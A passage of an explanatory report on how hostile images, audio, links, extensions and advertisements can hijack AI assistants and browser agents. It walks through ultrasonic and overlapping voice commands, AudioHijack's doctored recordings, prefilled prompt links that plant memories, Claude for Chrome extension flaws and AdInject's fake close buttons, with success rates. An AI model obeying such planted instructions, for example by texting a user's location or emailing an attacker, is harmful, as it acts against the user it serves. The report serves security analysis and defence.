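Here f is the frequency of the tone, t is time and m sets how strongly the command varies it. An ideal microphone would record x faithfully, and software would discard it as out of range. Real microphones are slightly non-linear and also record a little of x²:

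recorded signal = a·x + b·x²

Squaring x produces, among other terms, b·m·s, which is the command at ordinary speech frequencies. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, used this effect to attack an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three metres away. The attack requires sound to travel through the air to a microphone, so it does not work through a file that Ruth uploads.

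Advertisers also used ultrasound, in marketing software that tracked people across their devices (Morris, 2016, *Inaudible Soundwaves Expose a Spooky New Pathway for Hackers*). The software carried no instructions for an assistant, but researchers at University College London warned that it could expose millions of devices to attack.

### Talking over the user

Many current models process speech without first turning it into text, and some can operate other software. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested what happens when an attacker's command overlaps with the user's. They assembled 200 pairs of instructions, such as a user asking for the air conditioning to be turned up while an attacker asks for the burglar alarm to be turned off. The researchers voiced both with a speech synthesiser and disguised the attacker's speech in ten ways before mixing it with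 the user's. They also began the attacker's command with a phrase that imitated a system notice or said the previous task was over.

The researchers fed the mixed recordings to 11 models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the attacker's instruction, and another AI model helped judge whether it had. The table gives the results for six of the ten disguises.

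| Disguise of the attacker's speech | Average success, 11 models | Success on Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | 81.55% | 92.00% |
| Pulses | 75.50% | 91.00% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 90.50% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 70.50% |
| Changed speed | 42.32% | 78.50% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 16.00% |
| All ten disguises | 49.37% | 69.10% |

The ultrasonic figure is hard to interpret. These runs didn't use a microphone, so something else, perhaps a simulated microphone or the conversion of the file, must have brought the command into the frequency range that the models process. The foreign-language result is more informative because it needs no acoustic trick. The model can process spoken commands that a bystander hears but doesn't understand.

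Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, was the most vulnerable on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least vulnerable, at 26.95%, but without an attack it carried out only 42% of users' instructions correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's resistance may partly reflect difficulty in following speech. Across all the models, the attacks reduced the share of users' instructions carried out correctly from about 76% to 25%, so many victims would notice that the assistant had not done what they asked.

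In separate tests, the researchers played the sound through the air. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the source was directly in front of the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. On three other models, at distances of two to five metres, the foreign-language attack worked in 10 of the 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues present these as individual cases, not as a statistical estimate.

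The researchers also attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate apps. The phone carried out the attacker's command in about 60% of the inaudible attacks, and few of the 20 volunteers, all from the researchers' own laboratory, noticed anything. In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to its user's live location. The volunteer trials used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which suit an attacker in the same room better than one who has bought an advertisement.

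### A doctored recording

Ruth's gardening talk differs because she types her request and the recording is only material for the assistant to work on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker controls the recording and knows the model's weights but cannot see what the user asks. Their method, AudioHijack, works backwards from the reply the attacker wants to the changes in the sound that will produce it, much like Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method.

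Some audio models make that calculation difficult. They replace each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes:

code = the k that minimises ‖ e − cₖ ‖

where e is the vector for that stretch and the c's are the entries in the list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the gradient gives no guidance. When calculating the gradient, the researchers therefore treat the choice as a weighted blend of entries.

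They also had to allow for questions they couldn't foresee. They prepared each clip against 100 user instructions and tested it on 100 others. The loss they minimised was

total loss = L(wanted reply) + α · (distance from an ordinary echo) + β · (shortfall in attention)

with α and β setting how much the last two terms count. Attention is the model's own weighting of its input as it writes each token. The last term penalises the clip whenever the weight the model gives to the recording falls below a fixed minimum. In a comparison on one model, Voxtral-Mini, clips prepared for a single context succeeded 18 to 65% of the time on unfamiliar requests, while clips prepared for many contexts stayed above 77%. The 2023 experiments, with their one fixed request, could not show this.

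The echo term concerns what a person hears. Added noise tends to sound electronic, so AudioHijack gives each fraction of a second its own slight reverberation, which can pass for the acoustics of a room. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the result imperceptible, but they relied on signal measurements rather than human listeners. They also compared each doctored clip with a version of the original that already had an echo. Ruth might well notice that the talk sounds echoey, but she would have little reason to find that suspicious.

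The researchers attacked 13 open models, most with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including false claims, phishing links and unauthorised use of tools. The rates were only 15 to 42% for SpeechGPT, probably because its list of only 1,000 audio codes leaves little room for fine adjustments. Two models sometimes corrected a planted falsehood later in the same answer. Voxtral-Mini often asked for confirmation before emailing calendar entries to the attacker, which cut that attack's success rate to 59%.

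Most clips lasted 15 seconds, but the researchers also placed a doctored 15-second segment in longer recordings to make the small model Gemma-3n respond that it could hear nothing. This worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Doubling the segment to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89%. They did not test recordings longer than ten minutes, so the effect on a 40-minute talk is unknown.

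Chen, Wang and colleagues also sent doctored clips to commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Mistral, choosing only clips that had already worked on a local model. Phishing links appeared 67% of the time on Azure's Phi-4-Multimodal and 52% on Mistral's hosted Voxtral-Mini, both of which are closely related to open models. The rate fell to 14% on the larger Voxtral-Small, which shares only the audio encoder with the local model. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks still transfer poorly between model families.

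### Content that might appear on resampling

Services often convert a recording to a lower sampling rate, which means keeping fewer measurements per second. This can go wrong in the same way as shrinking a picture. At 16,000 samples a second, a recording can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz. If the software does not first filter out higher frequencies, a 15,000-hertz tone reappears at 1,000 hertz, well within the range of speech. In principle, an attacker could hide a command at frequencies people barely hear, and conversion without this filter would shift it into the range the model processes.

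Trail of Bits raised this possibility at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025. The abstract of its talk lists audio transformations among the processing steps that can enable prompt injection, alongside the image scaling attack the company had already demonstrated. It gives no audio results and names no vulnerable audio product. Standard converters filter first, so the attack would need a converter that filters badly.

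### Submitted or overheard

Suppose an attacker posts the doctored talk on a gardening site and Ruth uploads it for transcription. AudioHijack shows that the model can then go wrong if the attacker has that model or a closely related one. Its tests used general questions about speech, sounds and music, and it gives no separate result for transcription. The researchers did not publish a clip on a website, let a hosting service recompress it or wait for a stranger to choose it. They suspect that resampling and filtering would not remove the echo, but they infer this from the failure of a detection method and report no attack using a recompressed file.

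An audio advertisement must also be in the file that Ruth submits, which rules out one that plays beside an article. But podcast publishers often insert advertisements into the episode itself, so someone who uploads an episode for a transcript uploads them too. A 30-second slot is as long as the doctored segment that worked in a ten-minute recording. None of these studies tried putting such a segment in an advertisement. An attacker could have an instruction spoken openly in the slot without access to the model, but Ruth would see it in a faithful transcript.

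The overheard route has more evidence from real devices. Burger King broadcast an audible, harmless question into people's homes. Liu and colleagues used equipment near the victim to play a barely perceptible command that made a phone reveal its user's location. They also cite NUIT, a 2023 attack on older voice assistants that sent near-ultrasound from the victim's own speaker to the victim's microphone, which is closer to what a web page could do. *Sirens' Whisper* used near-ultrasonic sound to deliver jailbreaks to current speech-driven models, and listeners could not tell it apart from background sound alone. It measured whether models produced forbidden answers, not whether they acted against an innocent user.

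Press accounts sometimes merge these findings. Christian, in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack...*, describes a background video that takes over a nearby smart speaker or phone and exposes its owner's photos and bank accounts. AudioHijack does not demonstrate such an attack. Its experiments sent files directly to models, and it leaves tests on phones and smart speakers to future work.

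## Clickjacking and other interface tricks

The doctored chart and the doctored gardening talk reach the assistant only because Ruth submits them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested clickjacking as one way to lure people to hostile files. The technique is good at producing a single unintended click, but asking a chatbot about a picture normally takes several actions. Clickjacking is therefore a poor way to make Ruth submit a file unwittingly, unless the assistant has reduced those actions to one.

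### How a page steals a click

A web page can show another page in a rectangle called a frame. For example, a shop may frame a payment form, and a news site may frame a video. Browsers' same-origin policy stops the outer page's code from reading another site's framed page or pressing its buttons. But the outer page controls where the frame sits and how it looks, and can make it completely transparent.

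Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, a study from 2012, define the attack as one site tricking a user into interacting with another site's interface, which triggers an action the user did not intend. They see the root cause as a sensitive button that appears out of context. Suppose Ruth is logged in to Facebook and opens a page that offers her a free iPad:

1. The page loads Facebook's "Like" button in a transparent frame and places it exactly over its own "claim your free iPad" button.
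2. Ruth sees only the iPad button and clicks it.
3. The browser delivers the click to the uppermost element at that spot, which is the invisible Like button.
4. Facebook's code sends a request to Facebook, as it would after any click. The browser attaches Ruth's cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her logged-in session.

Facebook receives a valid request from Ruth's account after a real click and has no easy way to tell that she meant to press something else. The attacker doesn't need her password because she is already logged in. Attackers widely used this trick to spread links among people's friends, and they used a similar one with Twitter's "Tweet" button. In 2012 Huang and colleagues knew of no other kind of clickjacking that was widespread outside the laboratory.

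Some clickjacking attacks hide the real pointer instead of the button. The page draws a fake pointer some distance away, so the user's click lands somewhere other than where they aimed. Other attacks can swap in a different button just before an expected click, because people take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen.

*Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He and colleagues, 2014) traces the first warning about such tricks to Jesse Ruderman in 2002. The name "clickjacking" dates from 2008, when Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman drew wide attention to the attack on web pages.

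### How often people fall for it

In February 2012, Huang and colleagues offered people 25 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to follow instructions on an unfamiliar website. The site then ran a simulated attack on them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 27 versions of the task and, after exclusions, had results from 2,064 people.

In one version, a loud video advertisement played beside a "skip this ad" link. Anyone who moved the fake pointer to the link and clicked instead pressed a button that gave the site access to their webcam. Another version asked people to double-click, and a Google permission window appeared under the pointer between the two clicks, so the second click landed on it. A third was a game in which players clicked buttons as fast as they could for a chance at $100, and one of the buttons was a Facebook Like button.

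| Trick | People who pressed the target | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pointer, target gives webcam access | 31 of 72 (43%) | 4 of 68 with no trick |
| Window appears during a double-click, target gives access to a Google account | 43 of 90 (47%) | None |
| Fast clicking game with a fake pointer, target is a Like button | 83 of 84 (98%) | 83 of 84 in the same game without clickjacking |

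The 43% may be an underestimate of how well the fake pointer works, because only about half of the comparison group tried to skip the advertisement. Huang and colleagues calculate that if the same was true of the people under attack, the trick caught 84% of those who tried to skip it.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the game did just as well with a fully visible Like button and an accurate pointer, which left clickjacking almost no room to raise the rate. Players had got used to pressing whatever appeared. Huang and colleagues call this social engineering (manipulating the person rather than the software) and did not try to defend against it.

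Akhawe and colleagues tested five more attacks on 568 people, with success rates between 20% and 99%. In both studies, the participants were already on the attacker's page and expected payment for a task there. More than four-fifths of Huang's recruits were under 35. Ruth, who came to read about tomatoes, might be harder to guide around the screen. She would also have to visit the page first, perhaps by clicking an advertisement.

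### What browsers and websites do about it

A website can tell browsers not to display its pages in other sites' frames by sending an instruction with each page, either the older X-Frame-Options or its successor, the frame-ancestors rule. If Facebook applied the rule to its Like button, the transparent frame on the iPad page would stay empty. But Facebook wants other sites to display the button, and it cannot list every site it trusts. Companies that offer payment buttons or other small tools for other sites to embed have the same problem.

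Framing rules also don't cover separate windows. In the double-click test, Google had forbidden framing of the permission page, and the attack got round this by opening the page in its own window. A June 2026 analysis of the million most popular internet domains, summarised in OffSeq's *How has use of framing protection security headers changed*, found that most still lacked framing rules. Use of the rules had grown considerably over three years, although it fell slightly among the top thousand.

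A site can also defend against clickjacking by marking its login cookie "SameSite", which limits when the browser sends it. Under the strict setting, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that start on the site itself. Under the "lax" setting, it also sends the cookie when someone follows an ordinary link to the site. With either setting, the site is logged out when it loads in a frame on another site's page, so a stolen click there cannot use Ruth's account. Under the lax setting, a window that opens through a link may still be logged in.

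An entry in a vulnerability database, GCVE's *GHSA-RX3F-2WFJ-P6WV* (2026), records a disagreement about how far this protection goes. PLANKA, a project management tool, did not forbid framing. Its supplier argues that this does not matter because strict cookies leave the framed page logged out. The entry accepts that an attacker could not change anyone's projects, but warns that the attacker could frame the real site and lay a fake login form over it, into which Ruth would type her password.

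Huang and colleagues proposed that, before delivering a click to a sensitive button, browsers compare what the user sees on the screen with a clean image of the button and cancel the click if they differ. Browsers would also ignore clicks on a button that had only just appeared. In the double-click test, a delay of 250 milliseconds cut the number of victims from 43 of 90 to 2 of 91. When the researchers required people to move the pointer off the window and back before clicking, none of 88 was tricked.

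The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, adopted the core of this idea in a draft specification that let each website decide how long a button must be visible before a click on it counts. Akhawe and colleagues designed their five attacks to defeat it. They required the Like button to stay fully visible for at least a second in all five, which they thought was stricter than websites would adopt. The page directed the user's attention elsewhere or exploited a habit of movement. A browser cannot check whether Ruth has noticed a visible button.

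### Could a stolen click submit a picture?

To ask a chatbot about a leaf, Ruth presses the attachment button, picks a file, types a question and presses Send. An attacker who loaded the chatbot in an invisible frame on another page could try to trick her into pressing the two buttons. But her computer, not the page, displays the window for choosing a file, so the attacker could not hide it. The hostile picture would also have to be among her files, and the attacker would have to get her to select it.

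An attack that needs more clicks is also less likely to succeed. If an attack required three hijacked clicks, each with an independent 47% chance of working (the rate Huang and colleagues measured for the double-click trick), all three would work about 10% of the time.

An attacker could avoid the file window by getting the user to drag a picture instead. Huang and colleagues mention earlier demonstrations in which a page got users to drag something and so move content into another site's hidden frame. In principle, a puzzle that asked Ruth to drag a leaf into a basket might drop a picture into a hidden chat window. The chatbot's site would have to allow framing, work inside the frame and accept a picture dragged from elsewhere. The attacker would still need to get a question entered and Send pressed.

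Even then, neither Ruth nor the attacker would gain anything from the answer. If the chatbot sits in a transparent frame, its reply is invisible too, and an isolated chatbot can hurt her only through what she reads and believes. The exceptions are replies she later finds in her chat history and assistants that save something from the conversation for future use. A hidden click is more useful against an assistant that can act without her reading anything.

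No one appears to have published a demonstration of a web page clickjacking someone into giving a chatbot a picture or a sound. The nearest matches are database entries about OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Snyk's *Improper Restriction of Rendered UI Layers or Frames* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.19 as having a framing weakness, which clickjacking can exploit, but the listing does not demonstrate an attack on a user. VulDB's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot/Moltbot up to 2026.2.13 clickjacking* (2026) classes a different flaw as clickjacking, but a security scanner lists that flaw as "Deep Link Message Truncation (macOS)", which suggests a message that was cut short rather than a hidden layer.

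### Where one click is enough

A button marked "ask about this image" would remove most of the obstacles, because one click would send the picture and open the conversation. Whether a page could hijack that click depends on where the button is. A browser's own menus lie outside the page, so a transparent frame cannot cover them. A browser extension, a program that adds features to the browser, may put its button inside the page, where the page's code might be able to move or disguise it. The attacks reported so far on assistants in browsers exploit other weaknesses.

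One such opening is a link that starts an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) gives the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The prompt is part of the web address, so anyone who writes the link also writes the prompt. The link opens the assistant as a full page, so framing rules don't apply and Ruth is probably logged in. The prompt arrives as if she had typed it. A model that follows OpenAI's *Model Spec* would treat it as her own request, whereas it would give instructions in an attached file no authority by default.

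Microsoft describes prompts that run as soon as the link opens, although its illustration shows one that fills the input box. If the assistant waits for Ruth to press Send, the attacker needs her to click again. *Clickjacking (UI redressing)*, a guide from PortSwigger, which makes website-testing tools, describes how attackers combine clickjacking with forms prefilled by a link. The same combination might work on a chatbot that allowed framing, but the guide concerns ordinary forms.

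Security companies have found weaknesses of this kind in ChatGPT and Claude. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, and BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in ChatGPT that enable zero click data theft* lists one of them as a one-click prompt injection through a prefilled link. According to *The Vuln That Hits Before You Add Any Integrations* (2026), a second-hand account on a personal website, Oasis Security found that a link to Claude could include instructions that the user did not see but the model followed. Reading the input box carefully would not have protected Ruth from these hidden instructions.

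An assistant in a sidebar needs even less from the user, because it reads the open page. Perplexity's Comet browser and OpenAI's Atlas both have one, according to Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing*. In 2023, hidden text on a page steered the Bing Chat sidebar. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a hostile page, the summary could contain phishing links, fake account alerts, images from elsewhere on the web and QR codes.

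Images on the page may also carry the instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists text inside images, white text on a white background and comments in a page's code among the ways instructions can reach an assistant in a browser. The list does not include how often each method works.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies are already using prefilled links to influence assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that websites had put hidden instructions behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Ruth might press such a button at the top of a long article about blight. Her assistant summarises the article, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the gardening company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, it may recommend the company weeks later, when she has forgotten the article.

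Microsoft's researchers found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They traced the prompts to 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals, and one sold security products. Free plug-ins for adding the buttons to a website help explain how the practice spread.

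The report counts attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many users pressed the buttons or how many assistants stored the instructions. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Unlike Ruth with her chart, users who pressed a button can often inspect the evidence. Hovering over the button shows the address, including the prompt, and many assistants let users view and delete what the assistant has stored.

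The prompts that Microsoft found were all text, with no images or audio. Most included a request to visit a web page, and one included a request to read a PDF, so a link could presumably name a hostile picture in the same way. That would work only with an assistant that fetches files from the web. An isolated chatbot would receive the picture's address but not its pixels. For Ruth's chatbot, the practical danger of a prefilled link is that the attacker can put the payload in the prompt itself, without needing a picture.

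The buttons are not clickjacking in the strict sense either, because Ruth sees the button, means to press it, and gets what the label promises. She only misses the extra sentence. The practice shows that ordinary businesses will plant instructions for assistants when doing so takes little effort and looks like marketing, but it shows little about how they would get a stranger to upload a file.

### Simulated clicks and hidden frames

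Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets Claude models read pages and act in a user's browser. In late April 2026, the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw that it named ClaudeBleed. The flaw let any other extension, even one with no special permissions, send commands to Claude. In its tests, LayerX used it to share a Google Drive file with an outsider and to send an email on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

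A related problem remained, according to a July article in The Hacker News (2026). Claude's extension starts one of the nine tasks when it detects a click on a certain button on the claude.ai website. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that a script could create the button and start a task by simulating a click on it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

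In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Users who had turned on "Act without asking" had no such protection, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for them, against 7.7 in the default mode. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed the check was missing. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and says one line of code would fix it, but Anthropic had not fixed it by 14 July.

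This resembles clickjacking, but it doesn't need the user's click. A clickjacking page does, because the same-origin policy prevents it from pressing another site's buttons. A malicious extension may have permission to change pages on other sites, including claude.ai, in which case it can press the button itself. Ruth doesn't have to be tricked into clicking anything on the page, and a rule against framing would not help her. But she must have installed the malicious extension, or have one that an attacker has taken over, which is a much bigger requirement than visiting a website.

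An earlier flaw in the same extension did allow an attack from an ordinary web page. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how the extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA, and an old version of the CAPTCHA let outsiders run their own code in it. An attacker's page could load that version in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude any prompt. The user only had to open the page. In its demonstration, Koi took over a Google account.

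Like clickjacking, ShadowPrompt used a hidden frame, but to run code rather than to catch a click. It sent text rather than an image, although a capable attacker could have used the text to direct Claude to a picture. Koi, which sells software for monitoring extensions, reported the flaw in December 2025. Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January 2026, and the maker of the test repaired its part in February. Attacks like this stop working once someone corrects the particular mistakes they depend on. An attacker who makes a picture that Ruth wants to upload does not need such a mistake in her browser.

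### Fake assistant sidebars

An attacker can also replace the assistant with a fake one. In 2025 the browser security company SquareX built an extension that draws a copy of an AI sidebar on whatever page the user opens. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* reports that SquareX demonstrated the attack in Comet and Atlas and considers Edge, Brave and Firefox vulnerable too. The extension needs permission to change the pages a user visits and to store data, which many popular extensions also request.

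The copy is convincing partly because most of its answers are real. It passes each question to a language model, Google's Gemini in the tests, and changes the reply only on topics the attacker has chosen. Kaspersky describes three examples. A question about selling cryptocurrency produced a link to a fake version of the Binance exchange, and another link led to a file-sharing service that asked for access to the user's Google account. In the third, a user who asked how to install a program received correct instructions except for the final command, which would have given the attacker control of the computer.

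SquareX used an extension in its demonstration, but according to SecurityWeek, a website can also build a fake sidebar into its own pages. The extension is more dangerous because it works on every site. A fake on a single website is closer to clickjacking because Ruth only has to visit the site, and the fake deceives her about which program she is using. Kaspersky described the attack as theoretical at the time of writing, meaning nobody had seen criminals use it.

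An attacker who runs a fake sidebar doesn't need hostile media. They control the answer, so they don't have to steer a model with pixels or hope that a payload survives compression. Ruth might give the fake sidebar an innocent photograph of her tomatoes and still receive a recommendation for the plant clinic. The attacker would also see her photograph and question, which they couldn't do by planting a picture on the web.

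### People who carry the payload themselves

Criminals can also get past a browser's defences by tricking the user into running a malicious command. In an attack known as ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test for robots, with steps the visitor must supposedly follow to continue. The page puts a command on the visitor's clipboard, and the steps are to paste it into their own computer and run it, which installs malicious software. The browser doesn't stop this because the user, not the page, runs the command.

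ClickFix succeeds because its instructions look like routine troubleshooting and people rarely understand the commands that technical help pages ask them to run. It has no hidden layer and doesn't need a browser flaw. The clicking game that Huang and colleagues tested worked for a similar reason. Players pressed the visible Like button because doing so seemed part of the task.

The same approach could in theory work against assistants. Microsoft lists tricking users into pasting prompts as one way to plant instructions in an assistant's memory, although the cases it found in its 60-day review used links. The user-driven injection that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 also relies on pasting. In each case, the user unwittingly gives the assistant text that the web page could not deliver itself.

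Under the chart of diseased leaves, a page could instead suggest that Ruth save the image and ask her AI assistant which disease matches her plant. Those steps are easier than running a command, and they seem safer, since people upload pictures to chatbots every day. The page could even supply the wording of her question, so that an attacker using Chen and colleagues' one-line image attack, for instance, would not have to guess what she would ask.

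ClickFix is still only indirect evidence for this. Its victims believe that something is broken or that a page will not open until they finish the steps. Ruth, however, can read about blight without consulting a chatbot. She may also describe the spots to it, or photograph her own plant instead of uploading the chart. Neither the clickjacking studies nor the reports on assistants measure how many visitors would save and upload a stranger's picture because a page suggested it.

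## Malicious advertising

An attacker who has put the doctored chart on a website can pay an advertising company to bring gardeners to it. The attacker can target people who read about vegetables, and the advertisement then appears on sites those people already trust. Criminals already use paid advertisements to lead people to malicious software and fake login pages. Spreading hostile media this way is harder, because someone who sees the advertisement must also give the doctored chart to an AI model.

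### From buyer to page

Suppose Ruth opens an article about blight in an online gardening magazine, and the page has a space for an advertisement. An advertiser has already opened an account with an advertising platform such as Google Ads, uploaded an image and some text, and named a landing page, which opens when somebody clicks. While the article loads, Ruth's browser sends a request to an exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers who want to reach someone like her. The browser then fetches the winning image from an advertising company's server.

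The magazine's editors have probably never seen that image. They can block certain advertisers or subjects, but they mostly rely on the platform to check the image, the text and the landing page. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of advertisements aimed at web agents, argues that the commercial ties between the parties make these checks fairly lenient.

Software does most of the checking. Google's models use the age of the advertiser's account and patterns across its campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Google wipes out 602 million scam ads with Gemini on duty* (2026). By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most responsive search ads, which are mostly text, as soon as advertisers submitted them. It planned to extend instant review to other formats in 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google also verifies advertisers' identities. In Australia,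 98% of the ads people saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

Attackers can get around these checks. TechRadar's *As threats evolve, Gemini keeps our defenses one step ahead* describes criminals who steal advertising accounts and use generative AI to imitate known businesses. A stolen account may have a long history and a verified owner. The landing page is harder to police than the image because the attacker controls it. An attacker can show the platform's software a harmless page and send other visitors elsewhere, or replace the page after the platform approves it.

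### How much gets through

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. More than 602 million of the advertisements broke rules closely associated with scams. PPC Land reports that suspensions fell from 39.2 million in 2024 and that Google attributes the fall to greater precision. The number of suspensions is therefore a poor measure of how many criminals are advertising.

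Of the 8.3 billion advertisements that Google caught, it stopped more than 99% before anyone saw them, so up to 83 million could have run first. The percentage excludes any harmful advertisements that Google missed. *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (Courington, 2026) shortens the claim to "over 99% of policy-violating ads", which readers could easily take to mean all harmful advertisements. According to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026), VAB, a trade group for the television industry, complains that Google has not reported how long the scam advertisements ran or how many people saw them. VAB has an obvious interest in comparing Google with television, but both figures would help measure people's exposure to the scams.

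*Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how researchers at New York University and Radboud University looked for harmful advertisements that had passed Google's review. They collected 188,834 advertisements from Google's public archive and removed duplicates, leaving 112,761, all connected with software, mobile utilities or computer equipment. Their system, AdLens, searched these for deception using openly available AI models, several of them Google's own. It found 238 advertisements that frightened people with invented threats and 3,346 that made false promises. Together these had about 106 million views. Another 258 imitated system windows or showed little more than a button such as "Continue".

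The researchers reported more than 20 suspicious advertisements to Google, which judged most of them acceptable. In one case, 42 advertisements led to a website linked to data-stealing software. Google removed the one the researchers had reported, but the other 41 kept running. The sample doesn't represent all of Google's advertising, and AdLens works less well on advertisements without text, which would include a doctored photograph.

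*From UI to Code* (2026) examined 2,047 Android apps that carry Meta's advertising software and found 383 breaches of advertising rules, 200 of them in the content of the advertisements.

These figures all concern ordinary deception and rule-breaking. Google's report sorts blocked advertisements into 16 categories, and none is specifically for content aimed at AI models, though some of the broader ones might cover it. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a model that reviews advertising images and text, suggests why a new category is difficult. Its dataset contains 168,000 violations of established policies but only 32,700 of five new ones, along with about 480,000 acceptable advertisements that resemble forbidden ones. A platform that wanted to catch doctored charts would need similar examples.

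Ad-review software could easily read an instruction printed on a chart if it were set up to look for one. It would have more trouble detecting a faint perturbation. If the reviewer is an AI model, it might also follow the planted instruction instead of reporting it.

### The advertisement as lure or as hostile media

An attacker can use an advertisement as a lure and put the hostile image on the landing page. For example, a banner might show a tomato with the question "Which blight do you have?" and link to a page containing a doctored chart. Reviewers can inspect the banner without finding anything wrong, and the attacker can add the chart after the review. The chart also doesn't have to fit an advertising space or survive the platform's resizing and compression. However, the user has to click the banner, save the chart and ask an assistant about it.

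An attacker can instead use the banner image itself as the hostile image. Ruth then doesn't have to leave the magazine, but the picture is small, the platform examines it, and people rarely ask a chatbot about a banner.

Courington advises people to click the three dots beside an advertisement to find out who placed it, and to inspect web addresses before buying. Someone in a hurry might instead take a screenshot and ask an assistant whether the offer is a scam. If the image made the assistant vouch for the seller, the attack would mislead people who were seeking reassurance. Taking a screenshot might disrupt a faint perturbation in the image, but readable text would probably survive. A screenshot of a whole article could also bring a banner advertisement into a conversation about something else.

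No one appears to have published a test of either method on people using a chatbot. The available experiments attack web agents, which receive a page's advertisements along with the rest of the page. Rijo notes that advertising images appear on the same screen as a website's own buttons, and that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed the term "cross-site prompting" for attacks that exploit this.

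### Advertisements that agents click

*AdInject*, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2025, assumes an attacker with roughly the powers of an ordinary advertiser. The attacker cannot see how the agent works, test anything on it beforehand or learn what its user wants. This makes it a black-box attack, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed white-box access. The advertisement contains only text, images and links, with no code, so a click can only open another page.

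The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. They reasoned that the attacker controls the whole page that opens next and can mislead the agent more easily there, but they did not test what happened after the click.

The advertisement claimed to be covering something the agent needed for its task and offered a button that would supposedly close it. The tests covered 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of visual tasks on websites, and 43 from OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work. Of the OSWorld tasks, 17 involved operating the browser itself and 26 involved using websites. Depending on the test, the agent received a screenshot, a structured list of the page's elements, both of these, or a screenshot with the elements marked.

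| Model behind the agent | VisualWebArena | OSWorld, browser tasks | OSWorld, website tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–94% | 80–86% | 78–96% |
| Claude 3.7 | 38–67% | 47–67% | 36–45% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31–67% | 67–84% | 41–44% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | 22% | 24% |

The ranges cover the different ways of presenting the page. UI-TARS is a small model built for operating software. Wang and colleagues suspect it resisted better because it stays focused on the task.

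Whether the agents clicked depended on what the advertisement said. An ordinary coffee advertisement got no clicks, and neither did one that directly ordered the agent to disregard its instructions. A fake virus warning succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.7. The fake obstacle worked much better, apparently because clicking it looked like part of the task.

The researchers also used an AI model to guess from a site's homepage what visitors might want, and worked those guesses into the advertisement. This raised the attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 from 38% to 64% when the agent saw only the list of page elements. The attack already succeeded so often on GPT-4o that the guesses made little difference.

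Most of the tests used a pop-up that filled about 8% of the screen. Halving its size cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 94% to 38%, while enlarging it did not raise the rate. Banners succeeded 77% of the time and sidebar advertisements 81%, although sites without a sidebar showed a pop-up instead.

A user might not notice the attack, because the agent could often go back and finish its task. In one setting, GPT-4o completed 46% of its tasks with the hostile advertisement present and 45% without it.

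Wang and colleagues tried three levels of warning in the agent's instructions. A general warning about distractions, or about advertisements, left the attack's success rate above 92%. A specific warning against the fake close button reduced it to 57% when placed beside the user's request, but only to 89% when placed in the system instructions. They summarise the remaining rate as about 50%, lower than any figure in their results. A defender wouldn't normally know the wording of an attacker's button in advance.

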